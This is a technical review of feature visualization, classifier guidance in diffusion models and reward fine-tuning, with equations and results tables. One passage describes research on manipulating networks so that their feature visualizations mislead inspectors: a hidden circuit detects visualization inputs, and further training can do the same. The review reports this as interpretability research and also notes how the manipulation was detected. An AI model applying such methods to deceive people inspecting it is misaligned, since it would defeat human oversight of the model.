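"Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization" (Yosinski et al., 2015) tests four operations that alter the image between gradient steps, each based on an assumption about real images. Shrinking all pixel values slightly assumes that extreme values are rare. Blurring assumes that neighbouring pixels are mostly alike. The other two operations set pixels to zero, one when their values are small and the other when they contribute little to the activation being maximized. Both assume that the object fills only part of the picture.

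These assumptions are only roughly true. Olah and colleagues note that blurring removes real edges along with the noise, though some filters smooth an image while sparing its edges. Someone also has to choose how strongly to apply each operation. Yosinski and colleagues looked at the results of 300 random combinations and picked four that complemented each other, so the pictures partly reflect human judgement of what looks right.

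Nguyen and colleagues found that shrinking the pixel values at each step made their gradient-ascent images more recognizable but lowered the average confidence from over 99.99% to 98.59%. With stronger blurring, images for many categories never reached 99% confidence, though some were clearer.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. The optimizer then raises the average $\mathbb{E}_\tau[a(\tau(x))]$ over transformations $\tau$, which assumes that a picture of a goldfish still shows a goldfish after a small shift. Averaging removes fine patterns that depend on exact alignment. Stripes with a period of eight pixels turn into their own negative when they move by four, so if they raise a linear evaluator's score in one position, they lower it by as much in the other. The same shift barely affects a gradual change across hundreds of pixels. However,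 averaging doesn't remove a fine texture that activates the network wherever it appears.

In their standard recipe, Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, and shift it again by up to 8 pixels.

### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

The same recipe also changes what the optimizer adjusts. A Fourier transform $F$ rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Olah and colleagues optimize a list of wave coefficients $z$ and compute the image as $x=F^{-1}(w\odot z)$, where the weights $w$ make all frequencies equally strong in a typical photograph. Since magnitudes in photographs fall roughly as $1/f$ with frequency $f$, the weights do so too. A plain gradient step on $z$ then changes the image by

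$$\Delta x = \eta\,F^{-1}\big(w^2\odot F(\nabla_x a)\big),$$

which multiplies the part of the input gradient at frequency $f$ by $1/f^2$. For the same gradient, a wave that repeats 100 times across the image grows 10,000 times more slowly than one that repeats once. Olah and colleagues used the optimizer Adam, which moves all coefficients by similar amounts, so in their case the change in the image falls off more like $1/f$.

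This method adds no penalty and doesn't change which image scores highest, only the path the search takes to it. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. The score kept improving as they took exponentially more steps, which suggests the search had not finished. But the method reduced high-frequency patterns even without any other remedy.

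The benefit comes from the weights. Without them, the Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, and plain gradient ascent changes the image exactly as it would in pixel space. Zhu and Cangelosi's published algorithm has no weights, so if their code matches it, their cleaner images must come from the random shifts, rotations and rescaling.

Fel, Boissin and colleagués (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the 2017 recipe fails on large modern classifiers. The images it produced for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Their method, MACO, sets each wave's magnitude to its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases, so the optimizer can't reach most unnatural images, rather than just reaching them slowly. They fixed the magnitudes because evidence from psychology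 suggests that people recognize objects mainly by phase. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that MACO can't show a pattern with an unnatural spectrum, even if the network relies on it.

Fel and colleagues then removed parts of each method and measured the logit and the distance between the generated images and real photographs of the category in the network's internal representation. The figures below leave out an optional mask that hides unimportant regions.

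| Method | Logit | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.05 | 618 |
| MACO without random crops | 8.18 | 680 |
| MACO without random crops or noise | 11.7 | 707 |
| 2017 recipe | 3.22 | 673 |
| 2017 recipe without random transformations | 12.4 | 736 |

Each removal raised the score and made the images less like photographs. An experimenter who watched only the logit would discard every remedy.

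Fel and colleagues visualized the categories of a vision transformer with both MACO and the 2017 recipe, then tested the images on six other classifiers. These assigned between 48% and 84% of MACO's images to the intended category, compared with between 25% and 62% of the 2017 recipe's. They also showed 174 people two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked them to guess which copy activated a given unit more. People who had seen MACO's visualizations did better than those who had seen the 2017 recipe's, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualization.

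### Learned priors

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that fooling images exist because classifiers learn to estimate $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given the image, but not $p(x)$, how likely the image is to occur. A classifier's confidence therefore need not fall when an image is unlike any photograph.

A generative model can supply the missing prior, either by limiting the search to images that a trained generator produces or by adding the gradient of a learned $\log p(x)$ to each step. Both methods assume that the model's training data cover whatever the network responds to. Olah and colleagues say that this approach gives the most photorealistic visualizations, but that it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the prior. If a generator can draw only plausible birds, even a weak gradient from the network will produce one, and its feathers are little evidence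 of what the network responds to. This is a problem only when the goal is to understand the network rather than to make a good picture.

### How much of the realism comes from the evaluator?

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got natural-looking pictures from CLIP without any generator. They write the image as a sum of components at resolutions $r$ from 1×1 to 224×224, each enlarged to full size:

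$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

They then adjust all the components together to raise the CLIP similarity between the image and a prompt. A run takes 100 steps. Each step averages the gradient over three CLIP models and 32 randomly shifted, noisy copies of the image, though one model is enough. The resulting images include an erupting volcano, Cambridge on a winter night, and national flags that are imperfect but easy to recognize.

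Fort and Whitaker got the familiar noise-like patterns when they optimized the pixels directly. Shifts, noise and several models together added some structure, but the picture became coherent only with the multi-resolution components. They conclude that classifiers and similar networks contain rich knowledge of how to generate images, and that one only needs a good way to extract it.

The components work much like the Fourier weights. The 1×1 component sums the gradient from all 50,176 pixels of a colour channel and applies the total to every one of them, changing brightness uniformly. A checkerboard with one-pixel squares cancels out at that resolution, and essentially only the finest components can produce it. Before the tanh, plain gradient ascent therefore changes overall brightness tens of thousands of times faster than a fine checkerboard. Fort and Whitaker cite the spectrum of their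 images, which matches that of photographs, as a sign of realism, but the match is weak evidence about CLIP because the parametrization already favours low frequencies.

The subject matter must come from CLIP, since a stack of resolutions contains no information about volcanoes or the Swiss flag. Yosinski and colleagues found similar evidence in 2015. Their clean-up operations only smooth or delete pixels, so the classifier must have supplied the coherent structure, more than 100 pixels across, in some of their beetle images. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models gave particularly bad images, for no obvious reason.

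CLIP's score doesn't favour natural-looking images. Fort and Whitaker note that an image can match its target embedding almost perfectly and still look like noise to a person. CLIP supplies the content, but many images score highly, and the parametrization determines which of them the search reaches first.

Smooth images can also exploit the scorer through larger features. CLIP scores an image highly if it contains the words of the prompt, so optimization tends to spell them out in letters large enough to avoid a frequency penalty. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker subtract the similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". For some pictures, they also subtract "multiple exposure" to prevent overlapping scenes and add phrases about high-quality rendering. People chose these corrections after looking at the output and seeing what was wrong. Fort and Whitaker show pictures but no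 human ratings, and they say that quality varies between runs and prompts.

### Whether the pictures explain the network

A clear visualization can still mislead about what a neuron detects. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose visualization suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several images at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes and one curved the other way, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

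Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the method more systematically. If a visualization of the category "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They compared these activations in Inception-V1, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third.

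They also showed that someone who controls the network can choose what its visualizations look like. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualization in progress, and changes the network's response if it is a visualization. The detector was right 99.49% of the time. The visualizations could then show any picture they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second manipulation needed no detector, because visualizations activate units much more strongly than photographs do. It made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same visualization, with no change in accuracy.

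Their last argument is mathematical. Suppose a visualization works perfectly and finds the images with the highest and lowest activation. How well can one then predict the activation for any other image? A linear example with two pixels shows the difficulty:

$$f(x)=0.99\,x_1+0.01\,x_2, \qquad g(x)=0.01\,x_1+0.99\,x_2 .$$

Both functions reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical. But at (1, 0) the first equals 0.99 and the second 0.01, so no prediction based only on the visualizations can be closer to both values than 0.5 is. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks, convex functions and functions that only increase. Without further knowledge of the function, no way of interpreting the visualization can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint.

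This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that visualizations of ordinary trained networks are uninformative, and the study by Fel and colleagues suggests that some of them help people. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside real images.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds to the test of internal paths. The method starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximizes

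$$a(\tau(x))-\lambda\,\|h(\tau(x))-h(\tau(x_0))\|,$$

where $h$ is the activation of an earlier layer and $\lambda$ sets how closely the image must keep to the original. The result is the same photograph with the feature exaggerated. These images pass the test, and on average their activations are even more similar to those of photographs of the category than the photographs' are to each other. Part of this success is built in, since the images begin as photographs and pay a penalty for leaving their activations behind.

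The method can also add things that weren't there. Raising the "school bus" logit on a photograph of an iguana changes the picture a great deal, although the network had found nothing like a bus in it. The paper therefore uses a mask to limit the changes to regions that mattered to the original activation. In a test with people, participants' predictions about the network were right 58.4% of the time with these images, 55.9% with ordinary photographs as examples, and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant improvement, but each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the advantage over photographs is hard to rely on.

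Attacks on feature visualization have also improved. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) showed that further training can make a network's visualizations misleading with little loss of accuracy and without adding parts that an inspector could notice. Comparing the visualizations with the photographs that most strongly activated the altered features revealed the manipulation, because the photographs still showed what the features detected.

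## Classifier guidance: adding the evaluator's gradient to a diffusion model

Adding the gradient of a learned $\log p(x)$ to each step can restrain pixel optimization. A diffusion model computes this gradient, up to a scaling factor, at every noise level. During sampling, classifier guidance adds an evaluator's input gradient to the diffusion model's gradient, which steers the generator toward a chosen category without retraining it.

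### From Bayes' rule to a sampling step

Let $y$ be the category. For noisy images at step $t$, Bayes' rule states that

$$p_t(x_t\mid y)=\frac{p_t(x_t)\,p_t(y\mid x_t)}{p(y)} .$$

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image removes $p(y)$, which doesn't depend on it:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(y\mid x_t).$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term. The second is the input gradient of a classifier that recognizes categories in noisy images. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls this second term the "adversarial gradient".

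Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, turned this equation into a practical sampler. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, they replace the predicted noise by

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\gamma\,b_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t),$$

where $p_\phi$ is the classifier and $\gamma$ is the *guidance scale*. Bayes' rule corresponds to $\gamma=1$. A random sampler such as DDPM draws each new image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Multiplying a Gaussian density by $e^{g\cdot x}$ moves its mean by the variance times $g$ and leaves its shape alone. If the steps are short enough for the classifier's log-probability to be roughly linear over each one, guidance therefore only has to move the mean to $\mu+\gamma\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$.

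The classifier needs its own training because ordinary classifiers are not trained on noisy images. Dhariwal and Nichol built theirs from the first half of the diffusion model's architecture and trained it on ImageNet pictures with the same mixture of noise levels as the diffusion model.

### Why larger scales have no exact target

Multiplying the gradient by $\gamma$ is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power $\gamma$. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore described a larger scale as sampling from a sharpened target, $p_0(x_0)\,p(y\mid x_0)^\gamma$ up to a constant, which favours images that the classifier finds easy. But a diffusion sampler reaches a target only if it follows the noisy versions of that target at every step. For the sharpened target, the correct extra term is

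$$\nabla_{x_t}\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y\mid x_0)^\gamma \,\big|\, x_t\big],$$

an average over the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$. Guidance uses $\gamma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb{E}[\,p(y\mid x_0)\mid x_t]$ instead. The two agree when $\gamma=1$, but in general the average of a power isn't the power of the average.

The difference is large when the category of every clean image is certain. Then $p(y\mid x_0)$ is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing, so the sharpened target is the ordinary distribution of goldfish pictures whatever the value of $\gamma$. The correct guidance scale is therefore 1, and a scale of 10 makes the classifier gradient ten times too large.

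*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proved that guidance does not produce the sharpened distribution it targets. In two simple cases, it showed that samples gather at the edge of the category's distribution as the guidance scale grows. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Bradley and Nakkiran showed in 2024 that the DDPM and DDIM samplers produce different distributions under guidance, and that neither is the sharpened one. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch at every positive guidance strength in models that generate discrete symbols. People therefore tune the scale by looking at results.

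### Low and high scale in practice

The usual yardstick is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It passes generated and real images through Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, and compares the resulting internal vectors. If these have means $m$ and $m'$ and covariances $C$ and $C'$, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m-m'\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C'-2(CC')^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better, and it rises when generated images are unrealistic or less varied than real ones. The Inception score is high when the Inception classifier is confident about each image and the set covers many categories. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

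Dhariwal and Nichol tested guidance on a generator trained without labels and on one that already took the category as an input.

| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.2 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 10.9 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
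| With labels | 1 | 4.6 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.1 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

In the first experiments with the unlabelled generator, scale 1 gave finished images to which the classifier assigned the intended category with about 50% probability, but they didn't look like that category to a person. FID was also worse than with no guidance. At scale 10, the classifier's probability rose to nearly 100%, and the images looked like the intended category (Pembroke Welsh corgis, in the example).

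Surprisingly, the clearest exploitation came at scale 1, the weakest setting and the one that follows from Bayes' rule, and raising the scale removed it. With perfect networks, scale 1 would have produced corgis, so at least one of the networks was wrong. A plausible explanation is that the classifier's gradient was too weak early in sampling, when the sampler settles the large shapes. Later, the gradient could still raise the probability by changing small details, but it could no longer turn the picture into a dog. Dhariwal and Nichol did not test this explanation.

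A diffusion model trained with class labels can generate the requested category without a classifier. By Bayes' rule, adding the classifier's gradient counts the evidence for that category twice, even at scale 1. FID improves from 10.9 to 4.6 at that scale, then worsens to 9.1 at scale 10 as recall falls by half. The Inception score rises throughout, so it doesn't reflect the loss of variety.

Dhariwal and Nichol wrote that they could raise the scale tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples". Their evidence is how the samples look and these four metrics, which all depend on a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures.

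### An example with two variables

A small example shows what the diffusion model contributes. Suppose an image has only two variables. The first is a realistic property, such as how saturated the colours are, and its variance in the prior is 1. The second is the strength of a noise-like pattern that real images hardly contain, with variance 0.0001 and therefore a standard deviation of 0.01. Both average zero. The evaluator's score is

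$$s(x)=x_1+5x_2 .$$

The score's gradient is (1, 5), so the noise-like pattern accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the score gained by a raw gradient step. Raising the score by one point this way moves the image by (0.04, 0.19). The second component is 19 standard deviations along the pattern, and the result looks nothing like a real image.

Now weight the prior by $e^{\beta s(x)}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength. (This is also the distribution that maximizes expected score minus a KL penalty with a price of $1/\beta$.) By the rule for Gaussians used above, each variable's mean moves by $\beta$ times its variance times its weight:

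$$\beta\,(1\times 1,\; 0.0001\times 5)=\beta\,(1,\;0.0005).$$

Almost all of the movement is now along the realistic direction, which accounts for 99.75% of the gain in score. The noise-like pattern moves by a twentieth of its standard deviation per unit of $\beta$.

This also holds when the evaluator has many small mistakes. For the earlier evaluator with 786,431 mistakes of size 0.01, error made up 98.7% of the score gained from a gradient step. If the prior has variance 1 along the quality direction and 0.0001 along each of the others, weighting the prior by the score reduces that share to 0.8%.

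But $\beta$ has no natural limit. At $\beta=10$ the average image is at (10, 0.005), so saturation is ten standard deviations above normal, while the pattern has moved by only half a standard deviation, which nobody would notice. A prior penalises each kind of change more heavily the rarer it is, so it first blocks the noise-like changes that would otherwise raise the score easily. It doesn't measure whether people want more saturation, and a large enough reward for saturation outweighs it. If people like slightly richer colours but not garish ones, the score and the intended quality both rise at first, then quality falls while the score keeps rising.

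In this example, sampling with the scaled gradient produces the target distribution exactly because the score is linear and the prior is Gaussian. A real diffusion model has to estimate the prior, and its estimates are least reliable far from its training data. Chidambaram and colleagues proved, in their simple cases, that with any error in these estimates, a large enough scale produces samples outside the range of the data. *NatADiff* (2025), which uses guidance to make adversarial images, also reports that too much guidance can produce unrealistic images.

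The same example shows why the classifier should see noisy images. Consider an ideal evaluator that sees $x_t=a_tx_0+b_t\varepsilon$ and has to judge the clean image behind it. Its gradient along variable $i$, with weight $w_i$ and prior variance $v_i$, is

$$w_i\,\frac{a_t v_i}{a_t^2 v_i+b_t^2}.$$

| Weight on the noise, $b_t$ | Gradient along saturation | Gradient along the pattern |
|---|---|---|
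| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 |

When the noise is much stronger than the pattern, a noisy image contains almost no information about the pattern for the evaluator to use. The gradient points mostly toward the pattern only near the end of sampling, when the remaining steps are too small to move the image far.

### Does guidance work by attacking classifiers?

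In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) asked whether classifier guidance might improve FID and Inception score simply because its images are adversarial against the kind of classifier those metrics use. Guidance follows a classifier's input gradient, as an adversarial attack does, and both metrics are computed with another classifier. The suspicion was reasonable because errors often transfer between classifiers with similar training data.

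Their answer was to get the same improvement without a classifier. They trained one diffusion model to predict noise both with and without the category, by hiding the label from it at random for a share of the training examples (10% or 20% worked best). Sampling then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

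At $w=0$, this is ordinary generation with a label. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, a weight of 0.3 lowered FID from 7.3 to 2.4 and raised the Inception score from 82 to 158. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance had an FID of 2.97. A weight of 4 raised the Inception score to 421, but FID rose to 21.5. The method runs the diffusion model twice per step. When Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to compensate, FID was 3.04, slightly worse than with a classifier.

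The experiment shows that FID and Inception scores can improve without a classifier's gradient, so the improvement alone isn't evidence of an attack. But two methods can raise the same metric for different reasons, so the experiment can't rule out that the classifier's errors contribute to the scores of images made with classifier guidance.

Ho and Salimans did not get rid of the evaluator entirely. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(x\mid y)/p(x)$ is proportional to the probability of the category given the image. The difference between the two noise predictions therefore approximates the gradient of an implicit classifier, as they acknowledged. *RadAG* (2026) describes the method as tilting samples toward a higher "implicit reward", $\log p(y\mid x_t)$. Ho and Salimans correctly pointed out that their update isn't exactly the gradient of any classifier, because the outputs of an unconstrained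 network need not be the gradient of any function. However, an inexact gradient can still raise a score.

A better defence is that the implicit classifier probably makes different mistakes from a standard classifier. It comes from a network trained to model whole images, and Li and colleagues found that diffusion models make little use of the faint features that standard classifiers rely on. Exploiting the implicit classifier would then produce something less like adversarial noise and more like the exaggeration in the two-variable example. Ho and Salimans noticed that their strongly guided images had saturated colours.

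A more direct test is to run the images through classifiers that weren't used to generate them. Dinh, Liu and Xu (2023), in *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*, used ResNet, DenseNet and SqueezeNet networks to compare an improved form of classifier guidance with classifier-free guidance, after adjusting the guidance scales so that the methods had almost the same FID. The networks recognized the intended category in 83.3% of images from the improved classifier guidance and 87.1% of images from classifier-free guidance. The gap suggests that classifier guidance benefits slightly from the errors of its own classifier. But those errors can't be the main reason it works, because the other networks also recognize most of its images. All these networks were trained on ImageNet, though, and could share errors that only human raters would catch.

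### High confidence and poor features

Dinh and colleagues also collected examples of failures in ordinary classifier guidance. In some images, the classifier assigned the category with very high confidence although the animal was badly formed. One "leopard" had no proper face. Other images were well formed but monotonous. Pictures of Brittany spaniels mostly showed the front of the dog's face, and pictures of other breeds often repeated the same stretched pose or green grass background.

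They trace both problems to the fact that a classifier's probabilities sum to one. Raising the probability of "leopard" lowers that of "tiger", which discourages everything the two animals share, including much of what makes a big cat convincing. The few features that distinguish a category from similar ones raise its probability fastest, but a generator has to draw the whole animal.

Their remedy, progressive guidance, replaces the gradient for one category by a weighted sum over all of them:

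$$\sum_i s_i\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y_i\mid x_t),\qquad \sum_i s_i=1 .$$

The initial weights depend on the CLIP similarity between the categories' written descriptions. For a leopard, sampling starts with weights of 0.0022 on "leopard", 0.0016 on "tiger" and 0.0014 on "panther", with the rest spread over the other categories. The weight on "leopard" grows to 0.36 halfway through and 0.99 at the end, so the early steps can form a generic big cat before the later steps make it a leopard.

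At almost the same FID, this raised the share of images that the other networks recognized from 79.7% to 85.0%. The choice of related categories matters, so the method does more than weaken guidance at the start. When Dinh and colleagues began with equal weights on all categories instead, FID on a small unlabelled generator was 16.4, compared with 6.4 for ordinary guidance and 5.2 for their method. The method doesn't help when the diffusion model overrides the classifier and the finished image doesn't show the category. Such images get low confidence, so they are failures of control rather than exploitation.

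### Classifiers that have never seen noise

Training a classifier on noisy images is expensive, and impossible for evaluators that learned from people's opinions of finished pictures. *Training-free guidance* avoids it by applying an ordinary evaluator to $\hat x_0$, the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image. This changes the quantity whose gradient the sampler follows:

$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\big]\quad\text{becomes}\quad\log p\big(y\mid \mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]\big).$$

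The correct version averages the classifier's outputs over all the clean images that $x_t$ might turn into. The shortcut applies the classifier once, to the average of those images, which early in sampling is a blur unlike anything in the classifier's training data. In the two-variable example, where the evaluator is linear, both versions give the same gradient if it is backpropagated through the diffusion model. The gradients can differ when the evaluator isn't linear.

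In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 classifier to steer an ImageNet diffusion model toward a species of bird. They tracked the classifier's loss, which falls as the probability of the intended category rises. The loss became low both in a run that succeeded and in one that failed, so they could not use it to distinguish the two.

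To see where the gradients lead on their own, they removed the diffusion model and took 1,000 gradient steps from a random background. With a classifier trained on noisy images, the result resembled the target, a cock or a goldfinch. With the ordinary ResNet-50 it was unrecognizable. Their explanation is that noise smooths the classifier. If a loss never exceeds $C$ in size, then its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has a gradient no longer than

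$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} .$$

An unsmoothed network has no such limit.

Smoothing the ordinary classifier by averaging over noisy copies of $\hat x_0$ would take an impractical number of copies in so many dimensions. Shen and colleagues instead average the gradient over about ten random shifts, rescalings, colour changes and cut-outs, much as feature visualization does. With this averaging, the target's colours and shape appeared in the gradient-only images.

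They also changed the step size and tested the two changes together, using one CLIP model to guide the generator and a larger one to grade the results. Their method scored 27.7, compared with between 24.3 and 25.9 for four earlier methods, but the two CLIP models may share some errors. No method could place objects correctly for prompts such as "left to" or "below", which Shen and colleagues attribute to a weakness in CLIP. They also guided a generator of human movements with a hand-written formula for reaching a target and avoiding obstacles. They left out the averaging in that test because the evaluator had no neural network, so they saw no obvious problem with adversarial gradients. They conclude that the problem can't be fully eliminated for neural evaluators without training.

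*Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to off-the-shelf classifiers. With several adjustments, an ordinary ResNet-101 gave an FID of 2.19 on 128-pixel ImageNet, better than the 2.97 of Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier and the 2.43 of classifier-free guidance. This result is compatible with that of Shen and colleagues, whose text-guided tests required the evaluator to supply the entire subject. Ma and colleagues' generator already took the category as an input and had an FID of 5.91 without guidance, so the classifier only had to refine its images.

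### Calibration

Ma and colleagues made their adjustments to improve calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time on images to which it assigns a probability of 80%. They found that the noise-trained classifier was better calibrated than the ResNet when little noise remained, but worse when there was more. This fits the weak results at scale 1, where the early steps seem to have gone wrong.

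Replacing the sharp corners in the ResNet's activation function with smooth curves cut its calibration error from 0.34 to 0.07 and FID from 7.17 to 6.61. (These trials used 10,000 images, which gives higher values than the usual 50,000.) Another adjustment changes what the gradient favours. With $f_i$ for the logit of category $i$, they use

$$\nabla_x\Big[f_y(x)-\log\sum_i e^{\tau f_i(x)}\Big].$$

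At $\tau=1$ this is the gradient of the log-probability. Lowering $\tau$ weakens the push away from other categories, and at zero only the logit's gradient remains. FID fell from 6.20 at $\tau=1$ to 5.27 at 0.5. Olah and colleagues had found that maximizing a logit gives better visualizations than maximizing a probability, and progressive guidance also works by suppressing other categories less. These three different experiments suggest that suppressing other categories is a poor way to generate an image.

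Calibration alone can't guarantee a good gradient. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 10. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its accuracy. The theorem Ma and colleagues use to justify calibration therefore assumes that the classifier is smooth. Adversarial training acts on the gradient more directly. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), Kawar, Ganz and Elad report a comparison in which human raters preferred images guided by an adversarially trained classifier.

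Overconfidence also makes guidance fade. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks to zero as the probability approaches one, and Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that the most confident quarter of their samples had near-perfect confidence through most of the sampling. The rest of the process then runs practically without guidance. They tried two repairs:

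- Fine-tuning the classifier with a penalty for miscalibration lowered FID from 6.15 to 5.94.
- Penalizing predictions that stray from a softened target, which leaves some probability on every category, lowered FID from 2.19 to 2.13 and raised recall from 0.58 to 0.60. This needed no retraining.

These gains are small, and they are again measured by FID, which depends on an ImageNet classifier. The fading is also useful, because a log-probability can't rise above zero and the classifier's gradient therefore vanishes as its predicted probability approaches one. An aesthetic or preference score has no such upper limit, so its gradient can keep increasing exaggeration in the image indefinitely.

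### Guidance without the evaluator's gradient

A different kind of repair corrects the sampling instead of the evaluator. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes to leave the diffusion model's output alone and shift the input at which one evaluates it. For a linear score $s(x)=w\cdot x$, a short calculation shows that the estimate of the clean image under the prior weighted by $e^{\beta s}$ is exactly

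$$\hat x_0\!\left(x_t+\frac{\beta\,b_t^2}{a_t}\,w\right).$$

This reaches the intended target at any strength, which ordinary guidance generally can't do, but the target may still be bad. In the two-variable example, exact sampling at $\beta=10$ gives images that are ten standard deviations too saturated.

Shenoy, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling*, keep the classifier but use only its output. At selected steps, a ResNet-101 looks at $\hat x_0$. If the probability of the intended category is above a threshold, the sampler adds no guidance. If it is lower, the sampler finds the most probable other category, say "wolf" when the aim is a malamute, and steers away from it:

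$$\hat D=\omega\,D(x_t,\text{malamute})-(\omega-1)\,D(x_t,\text{wolf}).$$

Here $D$ is the diffusion model's prediction for a category, and $\omega$ grows as the classifier's confidence in the right answer falls. The classifier supplies one category out of about a thousand and a strength, rather than a derivative for every pixel. Any change to the image comes from the diffusion model's own predictions, so the classifier cannot directly add noise-like patterns that only it responds to.

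Shenoy and colleagues compared this with *autoguidance*, which steers away from the predictions of a smaller or less-trained model and uses no classifier. They measured distance from real images using vectors from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, so this measure is less open to the objection that Ho and Salimans raised against FID. They measured precision as the percentage of images that a classifier trained on real photographs puts in the intended category. All the methods in the table steered the same small generator, with settings tuned for each method.

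| Method | DINOv2 distance | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 68.3 | 90.0% |
| Classifier-free guidance | 51.8 | 94.9% |
| Autoguidance | 38.5 | 90.6% |
| Gradient-free classifier guidance | 40.7 | 95.4% |
| Gradient-free guidance and autoguidance | 34.6 | 93.5% |

Autoguidance is the fairest comparison because the gradient-free method also took its second prediction from a smaller, less-trained model. Compared with autoguidance, using the classifier raised precision by almost five points but slightly increased the distance, while the combination improved both measures. With a much larger generator, the combination lowered the distance from 24.8 to 23.1 and raised precision from 90.2% to 94.3%. Part of the gain in precision could come from errors that the steering and grading classifiers share, but shared errors don't easily explain the lower distance.

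As *RadAG* points out for such methods in general, autoguidance cannot target a particular evaluator's score, because its rule contains no reward. The gradient-free classifier method can, but only when the diffusion model accepts an input that names what to avoid. Such an input exists for categories but not for an aesthetic score, and people who want to raise the score have mostly used its gradient or trained the generator on it.

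## Fine-tuning a generator, or its starting noise, through the evaluator's gradient

Reward backpropagation raises a generator's average score over many prompts and many draws of starting noise. With $c$ for a prompt from the training set, it maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(c,\,G_\theta(x_T,c))\,\big].$$

One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and some starting noise, and run the sampler until the image is finished.
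2. Run the evaluator on the image, then run it backward to get the input gradient.
3. Carry that gradient back through the denoising steps, from the last to the first. At each step, work out which change to the weights would have raised the score, and pass the remaining gradient to the step before.
4. Add up these changes over the steps and over a small batch of images, and move the weights a little in that direction.

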